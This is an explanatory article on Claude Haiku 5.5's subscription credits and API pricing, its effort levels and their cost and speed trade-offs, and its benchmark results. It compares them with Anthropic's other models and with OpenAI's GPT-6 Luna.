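By early December, Anthropic had reorganized the plans but kept the amounts. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a single Max plan at $100 a month and directs heavier users to the Ultra plan. Ultra costs $200 and includes $200 in credits, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a consultancy's guide last updated on December 3, 2026. Subscribers who have claimed their credits and move from Max to Ultra partway through a billing cycle receive part of the higher amount immediately.

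A subscriber who pays $200 gets the same credits as in October, but Ultra's usage limits differ from those of Max 20x. According to IntuitionLabs, Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly usage and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts.

### What the credits are worth

An individual subscriber's credits equal the price of the plan, which Willison called "really generous". Anyone who was already spending $100 a month on the API and paying for Max now gets one of the two free. The credits are worth nothing to subscribers who have no use for the API, and they cannot save them for a later project.

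Large teams get less credit per person because of the $500 cap. IntuitionLabs lists standard Team seats at $20 a month with annual billing, for teams of 2 to 150 people. A team of 150 on standard seats pays $3,000 a month, so its credits are worth at most a sixth of the subscription, or $3.33 per person.

How much $100 buys depends mostly on the model. The table uses standard prices without the batch discount. The short request in the third row has 6,500 tokens of input and 1,300 of output, and the agent run is the 40-step example above.

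| $100 buys | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 1 billion tokens | 50 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
| Output only | 200 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Short requests | about 77,000 | about 3,800 | about 1,900 |
| 40-step agent runs | about 2,230 | about 149 | about 74 |

The Haiku 5.5 figures are for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With longer prompts, $100 buys 200 million tokens of input or 40 million of output. Before the cut in cache prices, $100 would have bought about 111 of the agent runs on Sonnet 5.5.

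A billion tokens is more than half a billion English words. To use that much input in a month, a program would have to send Haiku 5.5 about 23,000 tokens every minute. Most personal projects on Haiku 5.5 will use far less, and much of the credit will expire. On Opus 5.5, a developer who runs a few agent tasks each working day could use up $100 within the month.

### Comparison with OpenAI and with Anthropic's earlier plan

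According to Willison, OpenAI instead lets people use their subscription to Codex, its coding tool, for personal API use. API requests count against the subscription's limits rather than drawing on separate credits. Willison considers this the better deal for heavy API users, but thinks Anthropic's credits go "at least some way" toward closing the gap.

The reason is how the two companies count usage. Anthropic deducts API requests from the credits at full list prices, so $100 in credits buys $100 of tokens. A subscription limit can allow far more. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* described the limits of Anthropic's own subscriptions as "heavily subsidized".

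That article was about an earlier Anthropic plan that would have made subscribers worse off. From June 15, 2026, Anthropic intended to stop counting use of the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps against subscription limits and instead charge it at API prices to a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. According to The Decoder, the credit would almost certainly not cover what heavy users were getting from their flat-rate plans. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start.

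The October credits don't change the subscription limits. Anthropic confirmed on October 7 that subscribers who sign in to the Agent SDK or `claude -p` with their Claude plan still draw on those limits. They can switch to an API key to spend credits instead. For software built on these two tools, a Claude subscription therefore works much like OpenAI's arrangement, with the credits as an extra. The difference Willison describes remains for programs that call the API directly, where a Claude subscriber has only the credits and then pays the list price.

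## The effort setting and what it does to cost, speed and scores

Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with an effort setting, which has five levels: low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. In Anthropic's test of computer use, going from low to max raised the success rate from 42% to 72% and made each task almost nine times as expensive.

### How adaptive thinking works

Haiku 5.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, which Anthropic calls thinking. It tries an approach, checks intermediate results and drops what doesn't work. Thinking is adaptive, so a simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a multistep math problem triggers reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

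When an agent uses tools, the model usually does most of its reasoning right after a new message from the user. It can skip reasoning on later requests that only process tool results, even at xhigh and max effort. Reasoning per request also tends to fall as a conversation gets longer.

By default, Haiku 5.5 returns its reasoning as an empty block, so developers don't see it. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that a developer who asks to see the reasoning gets a summary written by a different model. Either way, Anthropic charges for the full reasoning as output. The `thinking_tokens` field in the API's usage figures gives the actual number of reasoning tokens. In one of Anthropic's examples, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

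Effort affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning and its tool calls, which become fewer and shorter at lower levels. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort influences how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask for missing information than to use tokens looking for it.

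### The five levels

| Level | Reasoning | Anthropic's advice for Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| low | As little as possible, none on simple tasks | Chat, short tool tasks, simple high-volume requests |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple queries | Most work, including agentic coding |
| high | On most requests that benefit from it | Knowledge work, longer agent tasks, strict instruction following |
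| xhigh | More often and deeper than high | Only if the developer's own tests show a gain |
| max | Most often and deepest, with no limit on length | Only if the developer's own tests show a gain |

The advice comes from Anthropic's *Effort*, which also warns that with low effort and long agent prompts, the model is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. For xhigh and max, *Effort* suggests comparing Haiku 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed.

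Haiku 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 default to high, so Haiku runs at a lower effort setting than the other two when the models are compared at their defaults.

Developers set a firm token limit with `max_tokens`, not with the effort level. This cap covers the reasoning and the answer together. If it is too low, the model can use it all on reasoning and stop before starting the answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. This is more likely at high effort and above. The cap applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total cost of an agent run.

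### Why higher effort costs more and takes longer

The price per token is the same at every level. Higher effort costs more because the model writes more tokens, and since it writes them one after another, the answer also takes longer. Willison asked for the pelican drawing at all five levels and reported the cost and time for the lowest and the highest:

| | Low effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
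| Output tokens | about 1,870 | 67,647 |
| Cost | 0.0936 cents | 3.3826 cents |
| Time | 7 seconds | 5 minutes 9 seconds |
| Output tokens per second | about 267 | about 219 |

The token count for low effort is calculated from the cost, and the speeds are the tokens divided by the total time. Because the prompt is so short, cost rose in step with the number of output tokens, by a factor of 36, while the wait grew by a factor of 44.

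Most of the 67,647 tokens were probably reasoning, since a complete drawing took fewer than 1,900 tokens at low effort. The reply would have exceeded Haiku 4.5's output limit of 64,000 tokens. Willison got a good bicycle frame at every level except low, so medium effort was enough for that part of the drawing.

The max-effort pelican drawing on Haiku 5.5 costs only 3.4 cents, but the same money would buy about 3,400 output tokens on Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet would be cheaper if it could draw an equally good pelican with fewer than that. If the prompt were longer than 100,000 tokens, the same Haiku reply would cost about 17 cents.

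### Switching reasoning off

According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can turn off Haiku 5.5's reasoning at low, medium and high effort by setting `thinking` to `disabled`. At xhigh and max, the API rejects requests with that setting. This contradicts Willison's claim that the model "doesn't let you disable reasoning".

Anthropic's model page from release day is also consistent with this. It listed thinking as "Adaptive (always on)" for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and only as "Adaptive" for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects `disabled`, but another setting turns off its reasoning before an answer.

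Turning reasoning off saves the most on requests with very short answers. Labeling a 1,000-token email with one word costs about 0.01 cents on Haiku 5.5 with reasoning off. With 312 tokens of reasoning, as in Anthropic's example, it would cost about 0.026 cents.

Anthropic recommends trying a lower effort level before turning reasoning off, because at low effort the model can already skip reasoning on simple requests. If a developer turns reasoning off and also asks for the answer in JSON, a format that other software can read, the model may skip a tool call that it needs. The model also doesn't reason first when the developer forces it to call a tool, because the response then starts with the call.

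For customers who ran Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the new default reduces the savings a little. The earlier example with a 5,000-token prompt cost 1.00 cent on Haiku 4.5 and 0.13 cents on Haiku 5.5. If Haiku 5.5 also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to 0.18 cents and the saving falls from 87% to 82%. The saving would disappear at 17,400 tokens of reasoning. A simple request is unlikely to use that many at medium effort, but the model used about four times as many on Willison's pelican at max effort.

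### Scores and costs at different levels

Anthropic published charts of score against cost per task for three benchmarks. *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives the values at low and max effort for two of them.

The first is OSWorld 2.1, in which the model operates a computer. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each completed task, including the money spent on failures:

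| OSWorld 2.1 | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 42.0% | $0.07 | $0.17 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 72.4% | $0.61 | $0.84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | $1.45 | $9.24 |

Even at low effort, Haiku 5.5 completes more than twice as many tasks as Haiku 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost per attempt. 量子位 describes this as half the price, but by its own figures the saving is much larger. It also labels the Haiku 4.5 result "Max", which may refer to a large reasoning budget, since that model has no effort setting.

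Low effort costs the least per completed task, but it fails on more than half of tasks. Over 100 tasks, max effort completes about 30 more than low effort and costs $54 more, or $1.78 for each additional completed task. That is probably worth paying if a person would otherwise have to do the work.

When software can check whether a task succeeded, a developer can run every task at low effort first and repeat only the failures at max. On OSWorld, 58% of tasks would need a second attempt, so the average cost per task would be $0.07 + 0.58 × $0.61 = $0.42. That is about 30% less than running every task at max, and at least as many tasks would succeed. The saving would be smaller if the tasks that fail at low effort also cost more than average at max.

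The second benchmark, GDPval-AA v2.1, covers professional work and rates models with Elo scores, as in chess:

| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Elo score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 1125 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 1620 | $0.87 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 735 | $0.24 |

We can't calculate a cost per completed task here because an Elo score doesn't measure how many tasks a model completes. Under the standard Elo formula, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, with a 390-point lead, would be expected to beat Haiku 4.5 in about 90% of comparisons. At max effort, it would be expected to beat its own low-effort work in about 95%.

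At max effort, a GDPval-AA task costs 3.6 times as much on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5. Every token is at least 50% cheaper, but Haiku 5.5 uses far more of them. Customers may therefore not get Anthropic's average saving of 75% at max effort.

On the third benchmark, the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Haiku 5.5's advertised score of 39.2% is also from max effort. At the default level it scores about 20%. 华尔街见闻 attributes this comparison to the news site VentureBeat, which took it from Anthropic's published results, so the 20% figure is Anthropic's own measurement. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself, the score also fell, by more than half between max and medium effort.

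The headline scores on the other two benchmarks, 72.4% and 1620, are also from max effort. A developer who chooses Haiku 5.5 for those scores but keeps the default effort setting should expect weaker results and a much smaller bill. Even at max effort, Haiku 5.5 scores lower on Terminal-Bench than the next model up, Sonnet 5.5, which scores 70.6% according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

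### Changing the level during a conversation

Some turns of a conversation need more reasoning than others, but changing the effort level between turns can cause a cache miss, because the API writes the level into the prompt.

Anthropic demonstrates this with three requests to Opus 5.5 about the same passage from a novel. The first stores 3,546 tokens, and the second reads all of them from the cache. The third switches from medium to low effort, reads nothing from the cache and stores the 3,546 tokens again. On Haiku 5.5, losing a cached history of 90,000 tokens this way would raise the charge for it from 0.09 cents to 1.1 cents, an increase that could easily exceed what the lower effort level saves.

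Developers can avoid this by attaching the new level to a single message, which leaves the cache intact. This feature is in beta, isn't available on every platform, and doesn't work while reasoning is off.

Developers can also reduce reasoning in many Claude models by adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating." Anthropic warns that this doesn't work reliably on Haiku 5.5, so the effort setting is the better control.

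### What "fastest" means

Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 the fastest small model it has released and the fastest of the 5.5 family. Its documentation rates speed only in words.

The claim is about standard speed. An Opus model can be faster than Haiku 5.5 in fast mode, which runs the same model in a different configuration at a higher price. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, it produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Anthropic offers it for Fable 5.2 and several Opus models, including Opus 5.5, but not for Haiku or Sonnet.

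Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to many different models, publishes speeds from its live traffic. It lists a median of 263 tokens per second for Opus 5 in fast mode, with a median wait of 1.0 second for the first token. Haiku 5.5 generated about 219 tokens per second in Willison's long run and about 267 in his short one. The short run's time is rounded to the nearest second, so its true speed could be anywhere from about 250 to 290. The comparison is rough because the Haiku figures come from two requests by one person and Vercel's numbers are for the previous Opus.

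Opus 5 in fast mode costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 100 times as much as Haiku 5.5 with a short prompt. If fast mode gives Opus 5 the full 2.5-fold speedup, its standard speed is about 105 tokens per second, roughly half of what Willison got from Haiku.

How soon the user gets an answer also depends on how long the model reasons before it starts to reply. At 219 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of initial reasoning add between 4 and 5 seconds, and 10,000 tokens add about 46. For live chat, the effort level can therefore matter more than the choice of model. Haiku took 309 seconds on the max-effort pelican, and a model running at 105 tokens per second could have written about 32,000 tokens in that time.

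### Settings that developers have to remove

The effort setting replaces the reasoning budget that developers set on Haiku 4.5, and a request that still contains `budget_tokens` returns an error. Anthropic lists several other changes for code written for the older model:

- **Randomness settings:** In place of `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, Anthropic suggests instructions in the prompt. This mostly affects applications that used the settings to get more varied text.
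- **Prefilled answers:** On Haiku 4.5, a developer could write the start of the answer and have the model continue it, for example with an opening bracket to get JSON. Haiku 5.5 rejects this even with reasoning off. Anthropic's structured outputs feature does the same job.
- **The old computer-use tool:** Haiku 5.5 returns an error for `computer_20250124` and needs a newer set of tools.
- **Requests for written reasoning:** If a prompt tells the model to include its reasoning in the reply, Haiku 5.5 may decline the request.

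Some older code fails without an error message. A program that takes the first block of a response as the answer may now pick up an empty reasoning block instead, so it has to select blocks by type.

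## Anthropic's benchmark results and what the tests measure

Anthropic published scores for Haiku 5.5 on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Haiku 5.5 beat GPT-6 Luna on all six that have a score for both models, and Sonnet 5.5 beat Haiku 5.5 on all seven. Rijo reproduces the full table:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
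| Office work: GDPval-AA v2.1 | 735 | 1437 | 1620 | 1840 |
| Office work: AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 614 | 1336 | 1578 | 1824 |
| Computer use: OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | 15.7% | 48.9% | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 10.2% | no score | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 18.7% | no score | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| Coding: Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0% | 16.4% | 39.2% | 70.6% |
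| Coding: FrontierCode 1.1 Main | no score | 42.4% | 46.4% | 52.1% (xhigh) |
| Visual reasoning: Chartography, no tools | 6.4% | 29.1% | 46.4% | 61.6% |

Anthropic includes Sonnet 5.5, a larger and more expensive model, in its benchmark results "for reference". The details of how the company ran the benchmarks are in the system card, its report on tests of Haiku 5.5 at release.

Artificial Analysis, rather than Anthropic, most likely produced the GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase results, since it built both tests and keeps the AA-Briefcase tasks private.

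Haiku 5.5's scores on GDPval-AA, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench were measured at max effort. Its other scores probably were too, because the only effort level marked in the table is xhigh, for Sonnet 5.5 on FrontierCode.

### Office work: GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals in those occupations based the tasks on their own work. A task might call for a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. OpenAI asked human experts to compare a model's work with a professional's.

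Artificial Analysis adapted the public tasks as GDPval-AA. Models work on them as agents, with a terminal and web access. A language model then compares two models' work on the same task, without being told which model produced which, and picks the better one.

From many such comparisons, Artificial Analysis calculates an Elo rating for each model. A rating of 1620 means nothing by itself, and only the differences between ratings matter. Under the standard formula, a model that leads by *D* points should win this share of comparisons:

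1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 100-point lead gives 64%. Haiku 5.5 leads Luna by 183 points, which gives about 74%.

AA-Briefcase also asks models to deliver finished files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 91 tasks in four scenarios, and its Elo rating combines comparisons of task success, analytical quality and presentation. The formula gives these win rates for Haiku 5.5 on the two tests:

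| Haiku 5.5 against | GDPval-AA | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 99% | over 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74% | 80% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 22% | 20% |

On both tests, Haiku 5.5 scores roughly halfway between Luna and Sonnet 5.5. It should still produce the better work in about one in five comparisons with Sonnet.

An Elo rating doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use, because a judge comparing two poor reports still picks a winner. Presentation counts on AA-Briefcase, so the tidier of two files with the same content can have an advantage.

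### Operating a computer: OSWorld 2.1

A team led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong released the original OSWorld in 2024. In the benchmark, the model uses real applications on a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One task is to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with transactions from a folder of receipts. A script then checks the computer's files and settings, so the model's method doesn't affect its score.

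Anthropic says version 2.1 of OSWorld measures long, multistep tasks. It is much harder than the 2025 version: Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on that version and 15.7% on 2.1. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, which is almost exactly Haiku 5.5's score on version 2.1. The match is a coincidence, and because the tests differ, it doesn't show how the model compares with people.

Anthropic's score is for an offline subset, presumably the tasks that don't need a live internet connection. Leaving out the others is reasonable because websites change, and a task that worked last month may be impossible today. But leaving them out means the score doesn't measure how well Haiku 5.5 handles login pages, pop-ups and slow-loading sites, even though Anthropic recommends it for browser use.

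It is also unclear whether 72.4% means that the model fully completed 72.4% of the tasks. 华尔街见闻 calls the figure a success rate. But an anonymous blog post about an earlier model, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 5 with New System Card and Benchmarks*, mentions a dispute over OSWorld 2.0, where partial credit pushed reported scores well above the share of tasks that models fully completed. The post is weak evidence, and the dispute concerns the previous version.

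If version 2.1 also gives partial credit, an agent that fills in nine of ten fields correctly could earn most of the points for a form that a person still has to fix. The OSWorld costs per completed task given earlier would then be too low for both Haiku models, but the ranking of the models would probably stay the same.

### Expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that about a thousand experts submitted, and kept only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. The exam has 2,500 questions, many of them in mathematics and the sciences. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

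Each question has a short answer or a list of choices, and a language model checks the reply against the answer key. One percentage point is 25 questions. With about 2,500 questions in total, chance moves a score by only about 2 points in either direction, so all the gaps between models in these two rows are real differences on the exam.

Haiku 5.5 scored 45.9% without tools and 57.4% with them. The tools on this exam are usually web search and code execution. They raised Haiku 5.5's score by 11.5 points but Sonnet 5.5's by only 7.6. Haiku 5.5 with tools did about as well as Sonnet 5.5 without them (56.9%).

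This suggests that search can give customers a larger model's results on difficult factual questions at a low price, although one web search costs as much as 20,000 of Haiku's output tokens. The exam may also exaggerate the benefit of search, because its questions have been public since 2025 and a search could find the answers unless the tester blocks those pages.

Luna has no score in either row, perhaps because OpenAI hasn't published one.

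### Coding: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 1.1

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit, launched Terminal-Bench in 2025. The model gets a terminal and a job to do in it, such as building the Linux operating system's kernel from source code. Automated tests check the result, and the model passes or fails, with no credit for a job that is nearly finished.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis, so one task is worth about 1.5 percentage points. If Anthropic used all 66, an average run looked like this:

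- **Sonnet 5.5:** about 47 tasks solved
- **Haiku 5.5:** about 26
- **GPT-6 Luna:** about 11
- **Haiku 4.5:** none

FrontierCode tests how well a model can change existing software, which in the current version, 2.0, means open-source projects. Automated tests check whether the change works, and a language model grades it against a rubric. Failing any one of the checks classed as "blocking" reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Anthropic used version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis now lists as a legacy test. If version 1.1 is graded similarly, a model needs more than working code to earn points on it.

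Sonnet 5.5 scores more than four times as high as Luna on one coding test, Terminal-Bench, but leads by only 52.1% to 42.4% on the other, FrontierCode. One possible reason is that Terminal-Bench jobs take more steps, so a weaker model has more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Sonnet 5.5 also ran FrontierCode at xhigh and might have scored higher at max.

For developers choosing between these models for coding, the most relevant test is the one that most resembles their work. Haiku 5.5 is a poor substitute for Sonnet 5.5 in terminal jobs with many dependent steps. On its product page, Anthropic likewise suggests Haiku 5.5 for direct edits and small, specific changes across many files, and Opus 5.5 for complex coding.

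### Visual reasoning: Chartography

Chartography tests visual reasoning and, judging by its name, uses charts or maps. Anthropic ran it without tools, so the model couldn't, for example, write a program to enlarge part of an image.

Haiku 5.5 scored 46.4%, up from 6.4% for Haiku 4.5, the largest relative gain in the table apart from Terminal-Bench. Part of the gain may come from the higher image resolution that Haiku 5.5 accepts, which makes small labels and closely spaced lines easier to read. A customer who shrinks images to save tokens could lose some of it.

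The model scored 46.4%, so it still misses more than half of the available points. Users need to check any figures it extracts from difficult charts.

### The lead over GPT-6 Luna

On the tests with percentage scores, the gaps in percentage points are:

| Benchmark | Lead over Luna | Gap to Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | 23.5 | 11.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| Chartography | 17.3 | 15.2 |
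| FrontierCode 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | | 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | | 7.1 |

Some of these tests are small enough for chance to affect the results. Treating each model's Terminal-Bench result as 66 independent passes and failures gives the lead over Luna a standard error of about 7.5 points. The lead is three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same would be true of the OSWorld lead, even if the offline subset had only 100 tasks.

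The 4-point lead on FrontierCode could easily be chance. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, and if version 1.1 is about as large, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the two models are best treated as equal on that test.

Rijo's copy of the table doesn't list an effort level for Luna, which is a more serious problem than chance. If Luna also ran at its highest setting, the comparison is fair, at least on performance. Otherwise, Luna's scores are too low to compare with those of Haiku 5.5 at max.

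The effort setting could greatly affect how Haiku 5.5 compares with Luna. At medium effort, Haiku 5.5's Terminal-Bench score drops to about 20%, not far above Luna's 16.4%. At low effort, it falls below Luna's published scores on two tests, with 42.0% against 48.9% on OSWorld and 1125 against 1437 on GDPval-AA. Under the Elo formula, that 312-point gap means Luna would be expected to win 86% of GDPval-AA comparisons.

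More effort helps partly because an agent works for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sonnet 5, an older Claude model, took around six times as many turns on GDPval-AA at max effort as at low. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost very different amounts for the same task. A customer should compare Haiku 5.5 and Luna at settings that cost about the same per task, but the table doesn't allow that.

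An independent test supports at least part of Haiku 5.5's lead. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench itself and measured a score of 33% for Haiku 5.5 at max effort, according to 华尔街见闻. This is lower than Anthropic's 39.2% but still twice Luna's score in Anthropic's table.

Training on the test questions may also have inflated some scores. The tasks in GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench are public, and a developer can include them in its training data by accident. AA-Briefcase is private, and Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna is larger there (242 points) than on GDPval-AA (183 points). If leaked tasks explained the lead in office work, the lead should be smaller on the private test.

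### The gain over Haiku 4.5

Haiku 5.5 is much better than Haiku 4.5 on every test with scores for both. The gain is 56.7 percentage points on OSWorld, 40.0 on Chartography, 39.2 on Terminal-Bench, and 35.7 and 38.7 on the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Its lead on the Elo tests is so large that Haiku 4.5 would almost never win a comparison.

Ratios such as "seven times better" are less informative because they depend on how close to zero the older model's score was. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the extreme case, since Haiku 4.5 scored 0.0% on it, which makes the ratio infinite. Yet Haiku 4.5 scored roughly 41% on the version in use when it came out, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Releases Claude Haiku 4.5, Making Near‑Frontier Performance the Free Default*. The model can use a terminal, but the newer test has no tasks easy enough for it to pass.

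Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, scores near the bottom because test makers replace a benchmark once models do well on it, and the new tasks are difficult for the models of 2026. Anthropic's main coding result for Haiku 4.5 was 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs that isn't among the seven benchmarks for Haiku 5.5. The difference between the two models would probably look smaller on older, easier tests, since Haiku 4.5 already passes many of the tasks.

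Much of the improvement is also not specific to Anthropic, since Luna was already far ahead of Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much of the gain from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 a customer could have had by switching to Luna instead:

| Benchmark | Gain from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | Gain from Haiku 4.5 to Luna | Luna's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 885 Elo points | 702 | 79% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 964 Elo points | 722 | 75% |
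| OSWorld 2.1 | 56.7 percentage points | 33.2 | 59% |
| Chartography | 40.0 percentage points | 22.7 | 57% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.2 percentage points | 16.4 | 42% |

The comparison with Luna is therefore more useful than the one with Haiku 4.5 for someone choosing a new model. The Haiku 4.5 comparison helps customers who still use that model decide whether switching is worth the trouble, since they would be getting a year's progress. Haiku 4.5 was also the only alternative in the Haiku class.

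### Anthropic's choice of tests

Artificial Analysis, an independent company, also runs five of the table's seven benchmarks in some version, which limits the concern that Anthropic could have picked tests on which its model does well. The company's Intelligence Index includes AA-Briefcase, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and newer versions of two other tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 questions that has replaced the full Humanity's Last Exam in the index. The company runs GDPval-AA separately.

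The other two, OSWorld and Chartography, are among the tests on which Haiku 5.5 beats Luna most clearly. It is more plausible that Anthropic chose these for their results, although OSWorld tests computer use, an obvious choice for a model that Anthropic sells for operating browsers.

A bigger weakness is that the seven tests have little to do with the simplest jobs Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for. None measures whether the model sorts messages into the right categories, writes accurate summaries or gives customers correct answers. Most consist of long or very difficult tasks, and most of the scores are from runs at max effort, while Anthropic recommends low effort for simple, high-volume requests. Sonnet 5.5's 31-point lead on Terminal-Bench is no reason to expect it to be much better at labeling emails, where both models may be close to perfect.

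Some tests in the Intelligence Index are closer to everyday work. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which a model automates work in business software, and a model gets no credit for a task if it violates a guardrail. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long PDF documents. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions and measures how often a model answers correctly and how often it makes up an answer. Anthropic's table has no equivalent measure of made-up answers, which matters for summaries and customer support.

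For sorting and labeling, customers can get better evidence from their own data than from benchmarks. At the earlier estimate of 0.026 cents per email with some reasoning, labeling 500 emails costs 13 cents. If the model gets 95% of them right, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether a higher effort level or a larger model could make much difference.

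## Independent tests and the comparison with other low-cost models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. When Haiku 5.5 came out, it scored 43 at max effort and 34 at medium effort, the default. The highest score on the index at the time was 58. The average task cost about $0.21 at max effort and about $0.05 at medium, according to 华尔街见闻.

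Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* shows that Haiku 4.5 scored 17 on the same index at $0.21 per task. At medium effort, Haiku 5.5 therefore scores twice as high and costs 76% less per task. Anthropic estimated a saving of around 75%, but for different work.

At max effort, Haiku 5.5 costs the same per task as Haiku 4.5 despite its lower prices, and it scores higher. It used about ten times as many tokens per task if every prompt was in the lower price tier, and fewer than that if any were in the upper tier.

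### Two versions of the index

The scores of 43 and 34 are from an older version of the index, almost certainly 4.3.2, which was in use when Opus 5.5 came out two weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 5 on October 27. The new version has harder tests, so Haiku 5.5 at max effort scores 36 on it.

| | Score, version 4.3.2 | Cost per task | Score, version 5 | Cost per task |
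|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $5.98 | 58 | $10.04 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 43 | about $0.21 | 36 | |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 34 | about $0.05 | | |
| Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 17 | $0.21 | 7 | $0.53 |

The older figures for Opus are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and the newer ones for Haiku 4.5 are from its *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. Opus kept its score while both Haiku models lost points, so the new tests separate large models from small ones more clearly.

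One reason is Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of 70 scientific research tasks done in a terminal. Haiku 5.5 scored 20%, while the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. The test makes up 15% of the index. If Haiku had matched Astra on this test alone, its overall score would be about 42. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, the office-work test on which Anthropic reports a large lead over GPT-6 Luna.

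Scores and costs from different versions of the test can't be combined. Haiku 4.5's cost per task rose from $0.21 to $0.53 between versions, although the model and its prices didn't change. If Haiku 5.5's cost at max effort rose in the same proportion, it would also be about $0.53.

Opus 5.5 at low effort scores 35 on version 5 and costs $0.98 per task, so Haiku 5.5 at max effort does about as well, probably for about half the price.

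The effort setting also affects scores more on the new version. The gap between low and max effort on Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29. On the old version, Haiku 5.5 scored 9 points lower at medium effort than at max. If that gap is the same on the new version, Haiku 5.5 would score about 27 at medium, its default setting, but the real figure could be lower.

The index consists mostly of English text tasks, so it barely measures Haiku 5.5's gains in reading images or its performance in other languages.

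### Terminal-Bench results

Artificial Analysis also measured lower scores than Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, max | 39.2% | 33% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | about 20% | 15% |

Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times. On average, a run solved about 22 tasks at max effort and 10 at medium. The max-effort result differs from Anthropic's by about four tasks. 华尔街见闻 attributes the difference to the test setup, and chance may account for some of it.

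Haiku 5.5's 15% at medium effort is about the same as the 16.4% that Anthropic lists for Luna. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different testers and Luna's effort level is unclear.

Haiku 4.5 ranks 109th of 240 models on the research institute Epoch AI's capabilities index, down from 16th of 144 at its release. Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 108 tokens per second, about half of what Willison got from Haiku 5.5 in two requests.

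### GPT-6 Luna's release and prices

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026 for summarizing, extracting information and answering straightforward questions, much the same work as Haiku 5.5 is meant for. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited Luna's low price to more efficient caching and inference (running the trained model). An OpenAI spokesperson said the price was permanent.

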